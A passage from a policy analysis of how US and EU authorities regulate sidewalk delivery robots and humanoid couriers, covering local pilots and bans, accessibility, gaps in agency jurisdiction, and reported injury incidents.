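Florida lawmakers considered going further. A *Senate Amendment* (Florida Senate, 2026) to the same bill would have barred local fees on delivery robots and opened bicycle lanes to them, but its sponsor withdrew it. A *House Amendment* (Florida House, 2026) filed a few days later also added bicycle lanes to the definition.

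The case for statewide rules is stronger for the robot itself than for its route. A robot with a two-mile range can easily cross a city boundary, and a company cannot build a different braking system for every suburb. But sidewalk width, crowds and school closing times vary from street to street, and the city gets the complaints. It would make sense for states to set requirements for weight, top speed, identification and insurance, and for cities to decide where and when robots may operate and how many to allow. EU machinery law already similarly separates product requirements from rules on use.

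### Permits, caps and refusals

Cities that are free to act often do so after the robots have arrived. In Glendale, California, Councilman Dan Brotman told LAist, a local news outlet, that the robots "just appeared out of nowhere". Serve says it works with cities before launching, but it acknowledged that Glendale's leaders were caught off guard, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*.

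In July 2026, the Glendale council rejected an immediate moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a citywide pilot for delivery robots. City staff had proposed a one-year pilot in a defined area, with at most 25 robots for each of the two operators. Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* reports that staff surveyed 38 businesses, and that the 13 restaurants that used robots rated the robots' usefulness at 7.5 out of 10. Some retailers worried about congestion on the sidewalk. One councilmember wanted the city to receive a share of the revenue as well as recover its costs.

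Serve told the council that its 20,000 deliveries in Glendale meant 20,000 fewer car trips, which assumes that every order would otherwise have come by car. Mayor Ardy Kassakhian, who voted no, objected that robots discourage people from going out to pick up a meal. If some of those customers would have walked, the robots replaced walking trips and added traffic to the sidewalk. The city could settle this fairly cheaply during the pilot by asking a sample of customers what they would have done instead.

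Decisions about sidewalk robots can be made ward by ward, as in Chicago. In March 2026, Coco Robotics and Serve had about 100 robots operating in the city under a pilot that the city council approved in 2022. Alderman Daniel La Spata then refused any expansion in the 1st Ward, after neighbors and disability advocates raised safety and accessibility concerns in a community meeting and a survey. The survey reportedly drew about 500 responses, 83% of them strongly opposed. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to answer, but an alderman would find it hard to ignore a majority that large.

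The Chicago 1st Ward alderman's decision on sidewalk robots left existing service in place, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). Wilkins's headline, *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*, makes the decision sound more drastic. In Glendale, the Crescenta Valley Weekly also had to correct an April headline that said the city had halted its robots.

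In early December, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported that Serve was moving into three more Chicago neighborhoods with over 48,000 residents. A group of Coco robots had blocked a sidewalk in the city one Monday morning. The company apologized and blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A limit on how many robots may start from one place might have prevented this, but a citywide cap would not have.

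Other cities have chosen similar tools:

- In August 2026, Culver City, California, approved a one-year pilot in which operators sign a user agreement with the city (*City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026*).
- San Jose officials proposed one-year permits with rules on speed and area while the two companies there had only 35 robots between them, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*.
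- Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood require operators to report data. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes cities that are exploring whether data and revenue from robots could improve sidewalks for pedestrians.

A few places have preferred to keep robots out. Jackson, Wyoming, unanimously banned them from sidewalks, streets and pathways (Buckrail, *Town Council prohibits automated delivery robots*). In November 2026, a Vancouver councillor proposed that the city drop its planned food delivery pilot. *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (Maloney, 2026) cites the privatization of public space, barriers to accessibility and the effect on local jobs. The concerns about privatization and jobs would remain even if the robots never touched anyone, so better sensors would not address them.

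Bans need not be permanent. San Francisco banned robots from most sidewalks in December 2017 and issued its first test permit in 2019, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

### Wheelchair users and blind pedestrians

Blocked sidewalks affect disabled pedestrians most, because they often cannot step around an obstacle. In 2019, the University of Pittsburgh paused its delivery robots after Emily Ackerman, a student who uses a wheelchair, reported that one had blocked a curb ramp while she was crossing the road. In Coral Gables, Anderson similarly complains that the robots straddle the center of the sidewalk and do not move aside for people with wheelchairs, walkers or strollers.

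Serve's director of accessibility, Yariel Diaz, replied that the middle of the sidewalk is the safest place to travel, away from opening car doors and people who step in from the street. If a robot cannot quickly get out of the way, it stops, and a remote supervisor decides what to do next. At crossings, it waits two or three light cycles to let pedestrians go first. One Coral Gables commissioner said that robots had stopped to let him pass.

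Both accounts can be true. A robot that stops has yielded to someone who can walk around it, but it is an obstacle to a wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk, who, as Anderson pointed out, may have to back up. A duty to yield does not clearly require the robot to make room. Missouri's law is better on this point because it prohibits robots from blocking the public right-of-way.

US accessibility design standards call for a clear path at least 36 inches (91 cm) wide. A delivery robot 50 cm wide leaves only 75 cm on each side if it stands in the middle of a 2 m sidewalk, but 1.5 m on one side if it keeps to the edge. For a wheelchair user to have the standard clear width to pass, the sidewalk must be about 2.3 m wide if the robot is in the middle and about 1.4 m wide if it is at the edge. A city could write those widths into a permit, requiring robots to keep to one side on sidewalks narrower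 than 2.3 m and to stay off those narrower than 1.4 m.

A quiet robot can reach a blind pedestrian between two sweeps of a cane. When Toronto considered a pilot, Councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam recommended a ban instead, calling the robots a hazard for children, older residents, and people with low vision or limited mobility. The proposed rules already required the robots to give audible signals and to yield. A humanoid carrying a parcel at chest height may be worse than a box-shaped robot in one respect, because a cane near the ground can pass under the parcel.

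Measurements of these effects are scarce. In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) observed a robot pilot program in Pittsburgh and interviewed passers-by. They saw robots distract and obstruct people and learned of possible accessibility problems. Such a study can show that a problem occurs, but not how often. Operators could supply some of the missing data, because their robots record every trip. A city that already requires data reports could ask how many times, and for how long, a robot stood still within 2 m of a wheelchair.

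Until such numbers exist, the complaints deserve some weight, even though they are not a representative sample. A wheelchair user who has had to reverse out of a robot's way once may avoid the street from then on, and would never appear in a count of incidents.

### A humanoid under a law for wheeled boxes

State legislatures wrote their statutes with small wheeled boxes in mind, but some of their definitions do not mention wheels. The Wisconsin bill defined a personal delivery device by its purpose, weight, speed and ability to run with or without active human control. A two-legged robot could meet this definition if it were light enough. The courier exceeds Wisconsin's weight limit and slightly exceeds Washington's, but it is more than 400 pounds under Pennsylvania's.

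The bill's requirement that the device be "intended primarily to transport property" is harder for most humanoids to meet. A manufacturer that sells the courier for deliveries can meet it, but one that sells a general-purpose humanoid cannot easily claim that the robot's main purpose is carrying parcels.

Florida, Virginia and Missouri require equipment that can bring the robot to a "controlled stop". Brakes are enough for a box-shaped robot on wheels, but a two-legged robot that stops by falling over has not made a controlled stop. Although the legislators probably never considered this case, an inspector could use the braking rule to ask for evidence of stability.

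Bans, like permissions, can miss robots that don't fit their definitions. Jackson's officials described the devices they were prohibiting as typically having one or more wheels and a motor of no more than 750 watts. If a town wrote those features into its definition, a humanoid with stronger motors and no wheels might escape the ban. That would not give it a right to use the sidewalk, and the town would again have to decide whether it is a vehicle.

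### A robot that carries nothing

The usual test is what the device is for, so an empty delivery robot returning to the shop should keep its status. A security robot that patrols a sidewalk, or a humanoid that walks up and down with an advertisement, falls outside definitions limited to devices for carrying goods. Utah's wording is a little wider, since it refers to "a delivery or other service".

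Oddly, this means that a 15 kg robot that films shopfronts may have no legal basis for being on the sidewalk, while a 250 kg robot carrying groceries does. A better definition would use weight, speed and stability, which determine how badly a robot might hurt a bystander. It would address purpose separately where purpose raises its own problem. Atlanta's council addressed purpose this way in October 2026, when it prohibited armed robots after a heated debate, according to Ritchie (2026) in *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott*.

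Florida has another category, the "mobile carrier", that might cover a humanoid porter. A mobile carrier needs no remote monitoring as long as its owner stays within 25 feet, so a shopper could take one along to carry bags but could not send it home alone.

### From the sidewalk into the lobby

A delivery robot's pedestrian status ends at the door of the apartment building. Florida lets the robot use sidewalks and crosswalks, but no statute of this kind gives it the right to enter private property, so it needs the consent of the building's owner. A resident who orders a parcel can perhaps invite the robot in, as with a human courier, but the owner's house rules may forbid it.

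Other duties also change when the robot goes indoors. Florida requires active monitoring only while the robot is on a sidewalk or crosswalk, so the contractor could stop watching as it enters a small room with children in it. The robot keeps its identification plate, and the insurance requirement refers to the operator's combined operations without limiting them to the street. A local speed limit for sidewalks would not apply inside.

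The building's owner can fill these gaps by contract. The terms might include a speed limit of 0.36 m/s near people, continued monitoring and a waiting place that does not block the elevator. But an owner who has never dealt with the retailer or the contractor may not learn that robots are using the lobby until one has already entered it.

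## Which authority is responsible, and how gaps arise

An authority can act only within its competence, the matters the law assigns to it. The law usually defines this competence by a kind of person, product or place. A labor inspectorate protects workers, a vehicle agency regulates vehicles, and a city controls its streets. These divisions rarely cause trouble in a factory, because nearly everyone near the robot is a worker. A courier robot also comes near customers, pedestrians and residents, and a labor inspectorate that can examine it in the warehouse may have no authority over it once it reaches the sidewalk.

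Authorities differ in their statutory triggers (the facts that bring a case within their competence) and in their powers. Some can examine a machine before anyone gets hurt, while others can do little until afterwards. A jurisdictional gap exists when no authority, or none with suitable powers, is responsible for a given risk.

### Four agencies in the United States

OSHA's authority depends on employment. An employer must keep its workplace free of recognized hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure its employees, even if OSHA has no rule for the particular machine. Inspectors can visit the retailer's warehouse before any accident, issue citations and propose fines. If the danger is imminent, OSHA can ask a federal court to stop the work. It has no power to recall a robot or to protect a pedestrian who works for none of the companies involved.

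The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for consumer products, and the definition of that term largely sets the limits of its jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. U.S. Congress' *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) covers articles for a consumer's use in a home, in a school, in recreation "or otherwise", but excludes anything that companies do not customarily make or sell for consumers. That exception probably applies to a courier robot that its manufacturer sells only to delivery companies. The person who receives the parcel arguably uses the robot too, but less directly than a customer who rides a company's rental scooter, because the recipient only takes a parcel from the robot.

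Household humanoids, by contrast, should count as consumer products. One example in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) is the Unitree R1, a home-capable humanoid that costs $4,900. The legal definition depends on how companies customarily sell an article, so the R1 should remain a consumer product even if a contractor buys a dozen for deliveries. The CPSC would then have more power over a household robot on the sidewalk than over one designed to work there.

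The CPSC does not generally approve products in advance. A manufacturer must certify a product only if a specific safety rule covers it, and Ingold reports that the agency has not finalized a mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. The agency can still act before anyone is injured. Its inspectors may enter places where companies make consumer products or hold them for distribution, and the government must refuse imports with a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury. After a hearing, the CPSC can order a company to stop distributing a product and to repair it, replace it or refund the price. If the hazard is imminent, the agency can ask a federal court to order a recall or seize the product.

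The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates motor vehicles. Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines these as mechanically powered vehicles "manufactured primarily for use on public streets, roads, and highways". Martin (2022) observes in *U.S. Micromobility Law (Major Road Work Ahead)* that NHTSA seems to take this to mean roadways, not sidewalks, which would exclude the courier. Most states also exclude delivery robots from their definitions of a motor vehicle, according to PBIC's brief *Sharing Spaces with Robots*.

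NHTSA can act quickly when a machine falls under its authority. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a robotaxi that has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the agency opened an audit of the data Tesla had used to certify the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October it opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petitioner had supplied three links to videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. Someone with similar videos of commercial delivery robots could complain to the city, but probably not to any federal agency that could recall the robots.

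The rules also differ between delivery robots on the road and on the sidewalk. Nuro's driverless delivery vehicle travels on public roads, so the company had to request an exemption from the federal standard for low-speed vehicles (NHTSA, *Nuro, Inc.; Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption*). The *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* (2021) from AAMVA, an association of motor vehicle administrators, reports that Nuro received one. A company that delivers groceries by sidewalk robot needs no such exemption.

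The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with unfair or deceptive business practices. It could act against a manufacturer that claimed its courier robot could detect every pedestrian when the company's own tests showed otherwise. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Bystanders cannot easily avoid a robot on a narrow sidewalk, but it is debatable whether they are consumers. The FTC can investigate before anyone gets hurt and order a company to end the practice, but it does not approve machines for sale.

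### Four kinds of authority in the EU

Market surveillance authorities in each EU member state check products on sale. A 2019 EU regulation lets them demand technical documents and access to a product's software, inspect without notice, and buy a sample under a cover identity to take it apart. If the courier robot poses a risk, they can order its manufacturer or importer to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The Machinery Regulation allows the same orders for a robot that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

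A product authority in the EU is therefore responsible for the courier robot, even though no consumer buys it. However, that authority's orders mainly bind the companies that make, import and sell the robot. If the contractor sends a robot with no defects down an unsuitable street, a different authority has to deal with the problem.

Labor inspectorates work under national law. In most EU member states, their inspectors can enter a workplace unannounced and stop a machine that endangers workers. EU workplace safety law protects only workers, although some countries also make employers responsible for the safety of the public.

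Road authorities and the police apply national traffic law. Where the courier needs a permit to use the sidewalk, the authority can refuse it before the first trip or withdraw it after a complaint.

Data protection authorities are responsible when a robot processes data about identifiable people. They can warn a company before the processing starts and ban it later. A ban on using camera images would in effect keep a delivery robot off the street if it needs cameras to detect pedestrians. But this power exists to protect privacy, and using it alone could make a robot less safe if the company removed the cameras and kept running the robot.

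### Who can act at each stage

The table assumes that the courier is neither a consumer product nor a motor vehicle under US federal law. It leaves out the FTC and the data protection authorities, whose powers do not depend on the stage of the trip.

| Stage | Who may inspect | Who may stop the robot | Who may order a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, US | OSHA | A federal court, at OSHA's request | No federal agency |
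| Shop, US | OSHA, for risks to staff | A federal court, for danger to staff | No federal agency |
| Sidewalk, US | City or state, if its rules provide for it | City, state or police | No federal agency |
| Lobby, US | No authority routinely | The building's owner, by refusing entry | No federal agency |
| Warehouse, EU | Labor inspectorate; market surveillance | Labor inspectorate | Market surveillance |
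| Shop, EU | Labor inspectorate, for risks to staff; market surveillance | Labor inspectorate, for danger to staff | Market surveillance |
| Sidewalk, EU | Road authority or police; market surveillance | Road authority or police | Market surveillance |
| Lobby, EU | Market surveillance | The building's owner, by refusing entry | Market surveillance |

The two cities differ most in the last column. Suppose a software fault makes every courier of this model fall when it turns sharply. The EU authority can have the whole model recalled, while an American city can only remove the robots from its own sidewalks. The next city might not learn of the fault until it has an accident of its own. An ordinary US court could order a company to stop using the robots, but somebody would have to sue first.

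In both cities, no public authority regularly watches how robots behave in the lobby. The building's owner can send the robot away but has no right to see its technical file. In the EU, market surveillance authorities can at least examine the same model elsewhere.

If the contractor used a household humanoid instead, the CPSC would appear in the last column at all four US stages. But Congress barred the agency from regulating risks that action under the workplace safety law could sufficiently reduce, so it would have to leave such risks in the warehouse to OSHA.

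### When no agency's trigger fits

An authority can deal with a danger only if the case triggers its powers, the authority doesn't leave the matter to another one, no higher law prevents it from acting, it can reach the company in control, and its staff understand the machine. A gap arises when no authority meets all of these conditions.

According to Martin, Segway's lawyers obtained an advisory opinion from NHTSA in 2001 that the company's two-wheeled, self-balancing platform was not a motor vehicle, because it was intended for sidewalks, stayed below 20 mph and had an unusual shape. All three reasons apply to the courier. Since 2005, NHTSA has interpreted "motor vehicle" to exclude vehicles with two or three wheels and a top speed below 20 mph, even if people can ride them on the road. *Two- and Three-Wheeled Vehicles* (2005), the NHTSA notice that proposed this interpretation, explains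 that the physical features the agency had used before were no longer reliable. Neither decision directly covers a robot with six wheels or two legs.

Other agencies face similar questions. In 2023, a dangerous-goods trainer asked the federal agency for hazardous materials whether cargo robots are "vehicles" under one of its rules. The trainer considered a four-wheeled warehouse robot clearly a vehicle but was less sure about a humanoid carrying boxes in its arms (PHMSA, 2024).

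A device that misses one trigger is still covered if it meets another. The CPSC could regulate the Segway as a consumer product because it was on sale to individual buyers. The commercial courier robot meets neither trigger.

That could change if robots move onto the road. In 1969, NHTSA considered whether nearly all states kept small "mini-bikes" off public roads and whether many people rode them there anyway. Missouri's law, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, permits delivery robots on roadways under certain conditions and declares that they are not vehicles. That declaration does not bind NHTSA, which applies the federal definition. If enough states opened their roads to these robots, NHTSA would have a better case for regulating them.

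### When agencies leave the matter to each other

A CPSC list for consumers assigns "industrial and commercial products that are not consumer products" to OSHA. The CPSC warns against relying on the list for legal decisions, but it shows how the agency sees the division of responsibility. That division works for a forklift, because the people it might hit are mostly employees, but not for a commercial robot on the sidewalk. The CPSC leaves the robot to OSHA because its buyers are businesses, yet OSHA cannot protect pedestrians because they don't work for the company operating the robot.

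Electric scooters are the closest real case. NHTSA's speed limit for small vehicles left scooter equipment to the CPSC, but Martin found that the CPSC had no regulations for scooters, either then or in 2022. When rental companies put large numbers of scooters on city streets in 2018, cities had to decide what to do. The gap was only partial, because although there was no federal standard for brakes or stability beforehand, the CPSC could still have ordered a recall of a dangerous model.

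### When a higher level blocks a lower one

In 2002, Congress moved low-speed electric bicycles from NHTSA's authority to the CPSC's. The law overrode inconsistent state product rules but left the states free to regulate how people ride the bicycles. The transfer left no gap because the CPSC already had a bicycle standard that could apply.

Delivery robots have no such federal standard. Missouri authorizes them on any sidewalk in the state "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a city has little room to keep them away from a crowded school entrance. West Virginia's ban on local limits similarly keeps cities from restricting hours and zones, even if the state sets no such limits itself.

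Federal officials have also tried to restrict state AI laws. According to Ingold, the Senate defeated a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, but President Trump's Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them. A successful challenge would create a gap wherever no federal rule replaced the state law. Ordinary traffic rules for sidewalk robots are a less likely target than laws aimed at AI itself.

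State law can also help a city. When the rental company Bird left scooters on Milwaukee's sidewalks in 2018, the city sued, relying partly on a state law that treated them as motor vehicles. Bird withdrew, and scooters returned the following year, this time with a city license, after Wisconsin changed its law. Atlanta, by contrast, permitted scooters in 2019 even though Georgia law still classed them as motor vehicles.

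### When the company is abroad or the agency lacks engineers

When a manufacturer is foreign, US and EU product laws partly fill the gap by making importers responsible. The Consumer Product Safety Act counts anyone who imports a consumer product as its manufacturer, so a contractor that imported household humanoids for its own use would take on a manufacturer's duties. NHTSA's law counts importers as manufacturers only if they import vehicles for resale. Border controls can also work well against hardware. Martin cites a 2016 report that Segway had gotten several rival products banned from the United States for infringing its patents.

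These controls are harder to apply to software and remote work. The courier's AI supplier can send an update over the internet without any importer handling it, and the remote operators work in a country where neither city's inspectors can enter their office. Remote work is already common in the industry. An article in CLM, a publication for insurance and claims professionals, reports that 1X's household humanoid NEO needs help for roughly 30–40% of its operation from a person in California who can see into the buyer's home. California's authorities can at least visit that person's workplace. For the courier, a city could require the contractor to give it the operators' logs and training records as a condition of the permit.

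An authority may have enough power but too few technical staff. AAMVA warned in 2021 that state and local agencies may lack the resources to monitor robots and enforce permits. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories that test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate embodied AI. Both are warnings about capacity, not documented cases of an agency missing a danger. A city official can check a robot's speed with a stopwatch and its insurance certificate at a desk, but measuring how often it fails to detect a child requires engineers, test sites and access to the software.

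### Missing rules or mismatched ones

Perlo and colleagues find an "alarming policy vacuum" in embodied AI safety, although they acknowledge that some existing laws help. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Robots will enter homes, shops and schools, where conditions vary much more than on the roads used by driverless cars.
2. No suitable process certifies that a robot can work safely across such places, and it is unclear which regulator should create one.
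3. Few tests measure what embodied AI can safely do, and no law requires companies to use them.
4. Rules on monitoring robots after deployment are vague about what to record, who should watch and who can intervene.
5. Governments should therefore require certification before public use and decide who carries it out.

The argument about testing is convincing because there are no standard tests for balance and person detection. Not knowing which regulator is responsible is a much more serious problem for the American courier than for the European one, which already has a market surveillance authority. Perlo and colleagues overstate how much outside checking the EU requires, since most manufacturers may assess their own machines. They call the EU's record-keeping rules contradictory because the Machinery Regulation requires a year of storage and the AI Act at least six months, but a company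 can comply with both by keeping the records for a year.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, denies that there is a regulatory vacuum and argues from these premises:

1. Product laws, technical standards and voluntary frameworks already cover important risks.
2. Each has a limited function. Product law deals with defined risks, robot standards with physical hazards, and management standards with a company's internal procedures.
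3. Together they still do not show regularly where robots work and what effects they have, or assign responsibility to everyone from the AI supplier to the operator.
4. The remaining problem is therefore a "mismatch among governance functions", and new rules should connect the existing ones.

Liu writes mainly about jobs, wages and market power and less about injuries to bystanders, but parts of the argument apply directly to those injuries. Liu wants large operators to report each system's model version, supplier, site and operating hours. With the operating hours, an authority could compare injury rates between two fleets, which it cannot do from a list of accidents alone.

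Liu also suggests measuring how long an institution takes to respond to a verified signal. A formal regulatory review would count as a response, but a public statement would not. By that measure, NHTSA responded immediately on the Cybercab and took 16 days to open a file on the school-zone petition. For commercial courier robots on American sidewalks, the federal delay has no obvious end, because no agency with recall powers is responsible for starting a review.

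The two positions are closer than the word "vacuum" suggests. Perlo and colleagues also want to build on existing laws, and Liu also finds that important functions are missing. The EU fits Liu's description better, since its authorities have strong powers but none is responsible for a robot all the way from warehouse to lobby. In the United States, there is a real vacuum at the federal level because no agency has the power to recall commercial robots used on sidewalks.

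A third view is that general duties already suffice. Employers must protect workers, companies must report dangerous consumer products, and EU manufacturers must make their machines safe even where no standard exists. These duties already cover new technology, so on this view authorities should enforce them before asking for new legislation. The Cybercab audit supports this view, because NHTSA used existing powers on a car without a steering wheel. However, each general duty applies only to particular people or products, and the US federal duties on workplaces and consumer products do not help a pedestrian hit by a commercial robot. This view is therefore much stronger in the EU.

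Much American criticism concentrates on robots in the home. Ingold writes that several agencies have partial jurisdiction and none has comprehensive authority, and the litigator writing in CLM says that no coherent US framework governs household humanoids. Both have a point about privacy and learning software, but physical safety is easier to regulate for household robots because the CPSC can recall them.

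### A lead agency, certification or a wider trigger

Ingold proposes either a lead agency or a new "National Robotics Safety Board" as a single point of accountability. This would help with incident reports, since it is currently unclear which agency should collect them all. Cities could also ask it whether a robot had failed elsewhere. But if neither OSHA nor the CPSC has the power to recall the courier robot, a board that coordinates them would not have it either unless Congress granted it.

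Extending an existing law would be simpler. The Consumer Product Safety Act already covers mobile amusement rides, which a business owns and its employees control. Congress could similarly bring commercial robots that work among the public under the CPSC, at least for risks to people who are not workers. The agency would then have recall powers over the courier without Congress creating a new institution. The CPSC would still need robotics engineers and the money to pay them.

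Perlo and colleagues favor mandatory certification before public use. Each robot would have a document describing its training, test results and intended surroundings, and lawmakers could restrict the robot to those surroundings. A national laboratory or private bodies would check the evidence, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. Ingold also wants assessment before sale, graded by risk, and would class a delivery robot without arms as a moderate risk and a mobile robot that can use its arms autonomously as a high one. The courier would move up a tier because of its arms, although its weight and balance may matter more if it falls on someone.

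Certification requires something measurable. A laboratory could already test a speed limiter, an emergency stop on a wheeled robot or an identification signal, but not balance in a crowd. Certifying the whole robot now might reassure the public more than the evidence warrants, so it would be better to start with the testable parts. Ingold suggests that manufacturers could also get advance approval for planned kinds of software update, as makers of medical software can. This would avoid a full reassessment after every change.

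Ingold concedes that assessments before sale would add costs and could disadvantage US companies, and considers new federal frameworks unlikely in the near term. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that companies might improve safety without regulation to win customers, but they expect competition to also push companies to compromise on safety. For sidewalk robots, winning customers is a weak incentive to improve safety because the people at risk are often not the customers.

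Recent federal proposals concentrate on cars. Perlo and colleagues describe AV STEP, a proposed program under which makers of approved driverless cars would share details of how the cars are developed and operated. They think it could extend to other robots but say it is unclear who would run it. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which supporters say would set national standards to keep autonomous vehicles from getting in the way of emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A humanoid that blocks paramedics in a lobby raises a similar problem, but the bill is about autonomous vehicles. A news search found no federal bill on sidewalk robots, though one may exist.

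The Digital Omnibus did not create a robot authority in the EU. The EU has less need of one because market surveillance already covers the courier robot's design. It would gain more from requiring the contractor to tell both the market surveillance authority and the road authority where its robots run and which software they use. If a robot had a fault in one city, inspectors could then find the same model in other cities.

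## What the record of injuries shows

Robots have hurt people in public, but few companies publish enough information to work out how often. An incident is an event in which a robot injures someone or damages something. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused such harm but didn't, such as a robot rolling off the curb just behind a cyclist. A rate of harm is the number of injuries divided by a measure of use, such as kilometers traveled or hours of operation.

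A count of incidents alone is a poor guide to safety. Suppose one company's robots injure five people over 20 million km, while another's injure one person over 1 million km. The second company's robots have injured fewer people, but their injury rate per kilometre is four times as high.

*Starship Technologies*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, lists five incidents involving the company's delivery robots between 2020 and 2026, two of them with reported injuries. In the other three, a robot hit a car's bumper in Texas, a freight train ran over a robot stranded on a railroad crossing in Oregon, and a robot on a Los Angeles campus got stuck in a planter and fell down some stairs. The list may be incomplete, because the database began with cases that the press or researchers had covered, since no general law required reports on intelligent systems. If it were complete, five incidents would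 be remarkably few, given that Starship reports more than 125,000 road crossings a day.

### Pedestrians hit by turning or reversing robots

On 22 September 2023, a Starship robot knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes the university police report. The robot drove away moments after she fell, then reversed a second time. The officer recorded a cut on her arm, and Starship gave video from the robot to the police.

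Perez alleges much more serious harm, including a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment. The allegation doesn't contradict the police report, since an officer at the scene can see a cut but not a fracture.

It is unclear what moved the robot. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), Perez alleges that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backward into her. In the first case, the robot's own software probably moved it. Starship's records of remote commands, if it kept them, should show which happened. The suit was new in July 2026, and neither outlet reports a court finding or an official penalty.

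Retellings have made the collision sound worse. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an allegation that the robot rammed Perez repeatedly as she tried to get up. KYMA's account of the police report mentions a second reversal but no second impact.

A milder collision in Philadelphia in April 2026 is less disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) reports that a robot made by Avride, which delivers for Uber Eats, hit 25-year-old Li Gordon-Washington from behind. She said it kept coming at her once or twice more, and it left her with a scratch. Avride acknowledged "minor contact" and said that its autonomous robot was completing a turn. The robot weighs about 150 pounds (68 kg), more than the courier, so it could knock over a frail person if it kept turning after touching them.

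### Collisions on the roadway

In the New Jersey case, cyclist Conor Shannon collided with an Avride robot in a Jersey City bike lane on 22 October 2025. The Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* reports that he suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. A witness told News 12 that the robot pulled directly into his path. As of mid-May 2026, Shannon's lawyer had not filed the planned suit against Uber and Avride.

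Avride confirmed that an incident took place but declined to discuss it. The company had promised on its website that "collisions with people and obstacles are out of the question". It describes its robots as fully autonomous, which suggests that software was in control, but nobody has published the robot's records, and these reports do not mention any official finding.

A similar claim is pending in Texas. Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025) reports that an electric-bike rider is seeking up to $250,000 over a collision in September 2024. The rider alleges that the robot failed to yield at an intersection, and Avride denies this.

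The crash in Tallinn on 26 October 2026 injured more people. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a Starship robot entered a crosswalk against a red light at about 6 p.m. A city bus braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The robot touched none of the injured, so a count of people hit by robots would not include them.

Starship accepted that the robot had misread the signal, which suggests a problem with the robot's software. According to The Machine Record, the company blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Its head of operations told reporters that "exceptional situations do occur", but darkness and bright advertisements are ordinary in a city. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction and announced software changes.

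Even very rare errors matter at this scale. If robots misread a signal once in 10 million crossings, a company whose robots make 125,000 crossings a day would have one such error every 80 days on average. Most of these errors would injure nobody, because often no vehicle would be coming.

The transport company alleged that the robot left before the police arrived and said this might be an offense. Starship replied that data sent back by the robot showed it had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. The police were to establish what happened. The Machine Record does not link to any document from a regulator or court.

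In several of these cases, the robot kept moving after the collision. A witness in Jersey City had to block the robot with her leg, and the robots in Arizona and Philadelphia reportedly moved toward the person they had just hit. A robot should therefore stop after any contact with a person and wait for a remote operator to check the scene. If the robot is in a traffic lane, it may be safer for it to move to the curb first, as Starship says its robot did in Tallinn.

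The reports also suggest testing changes of direction close to people and entry into a roadway or bike lane before other situations. But the sample is small, and journalists are more likely to hear about serious injuries than minor ones. Some incidents cause only property damage. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) describes robots breaking glass in Chicago and Valence without reported injuries.

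### Humanoids at public events

The clearest case involving a humanoid is a near miss at a lantern festival in Taishan, China, in February 2025. An H1 robot made by the Chinese company Unitree was performing there. When it reached the barrier in front of the spectators, it appeared to lunge at an elderly woman, and its head almost hit her. In an article on ScienceAlert, researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska reject the popular explanation that AI caused the lunge. They point out that users control H1 robots with a handheld joystick.

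That explanation is plausible, but the article cites no official investigation and doesn't establish who or what was controlling the robot. Even when an operator steers with a joystick, software normally keeps the robot balanced. A humanoid that trips may step forward quickly to catch itself, which could look like a lunge. To find the cause, an investigator would need records of the operator's commands, the robot's joint movements and any programmed routine from the same few seconds.

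The barrier did not keep the robot away from the crowd behind it. An organizer could mark a line that the robot may not cross, inside the barrier and at least the robot's height away from the barrier. Prather and Keller's group illustrated a safety zone of this kind.

Many online clips show humanoid robots hitting people or falling near them. When a clip has no confirmed date or place and no account from the robot's operators, viewers cannot tell whether a person, a program or a loss of balance caused the movement. Some clips may be staged. Such clips can suggest dangers to test for, but they are unsuitable for counting injuries.

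### Who has to report an injury

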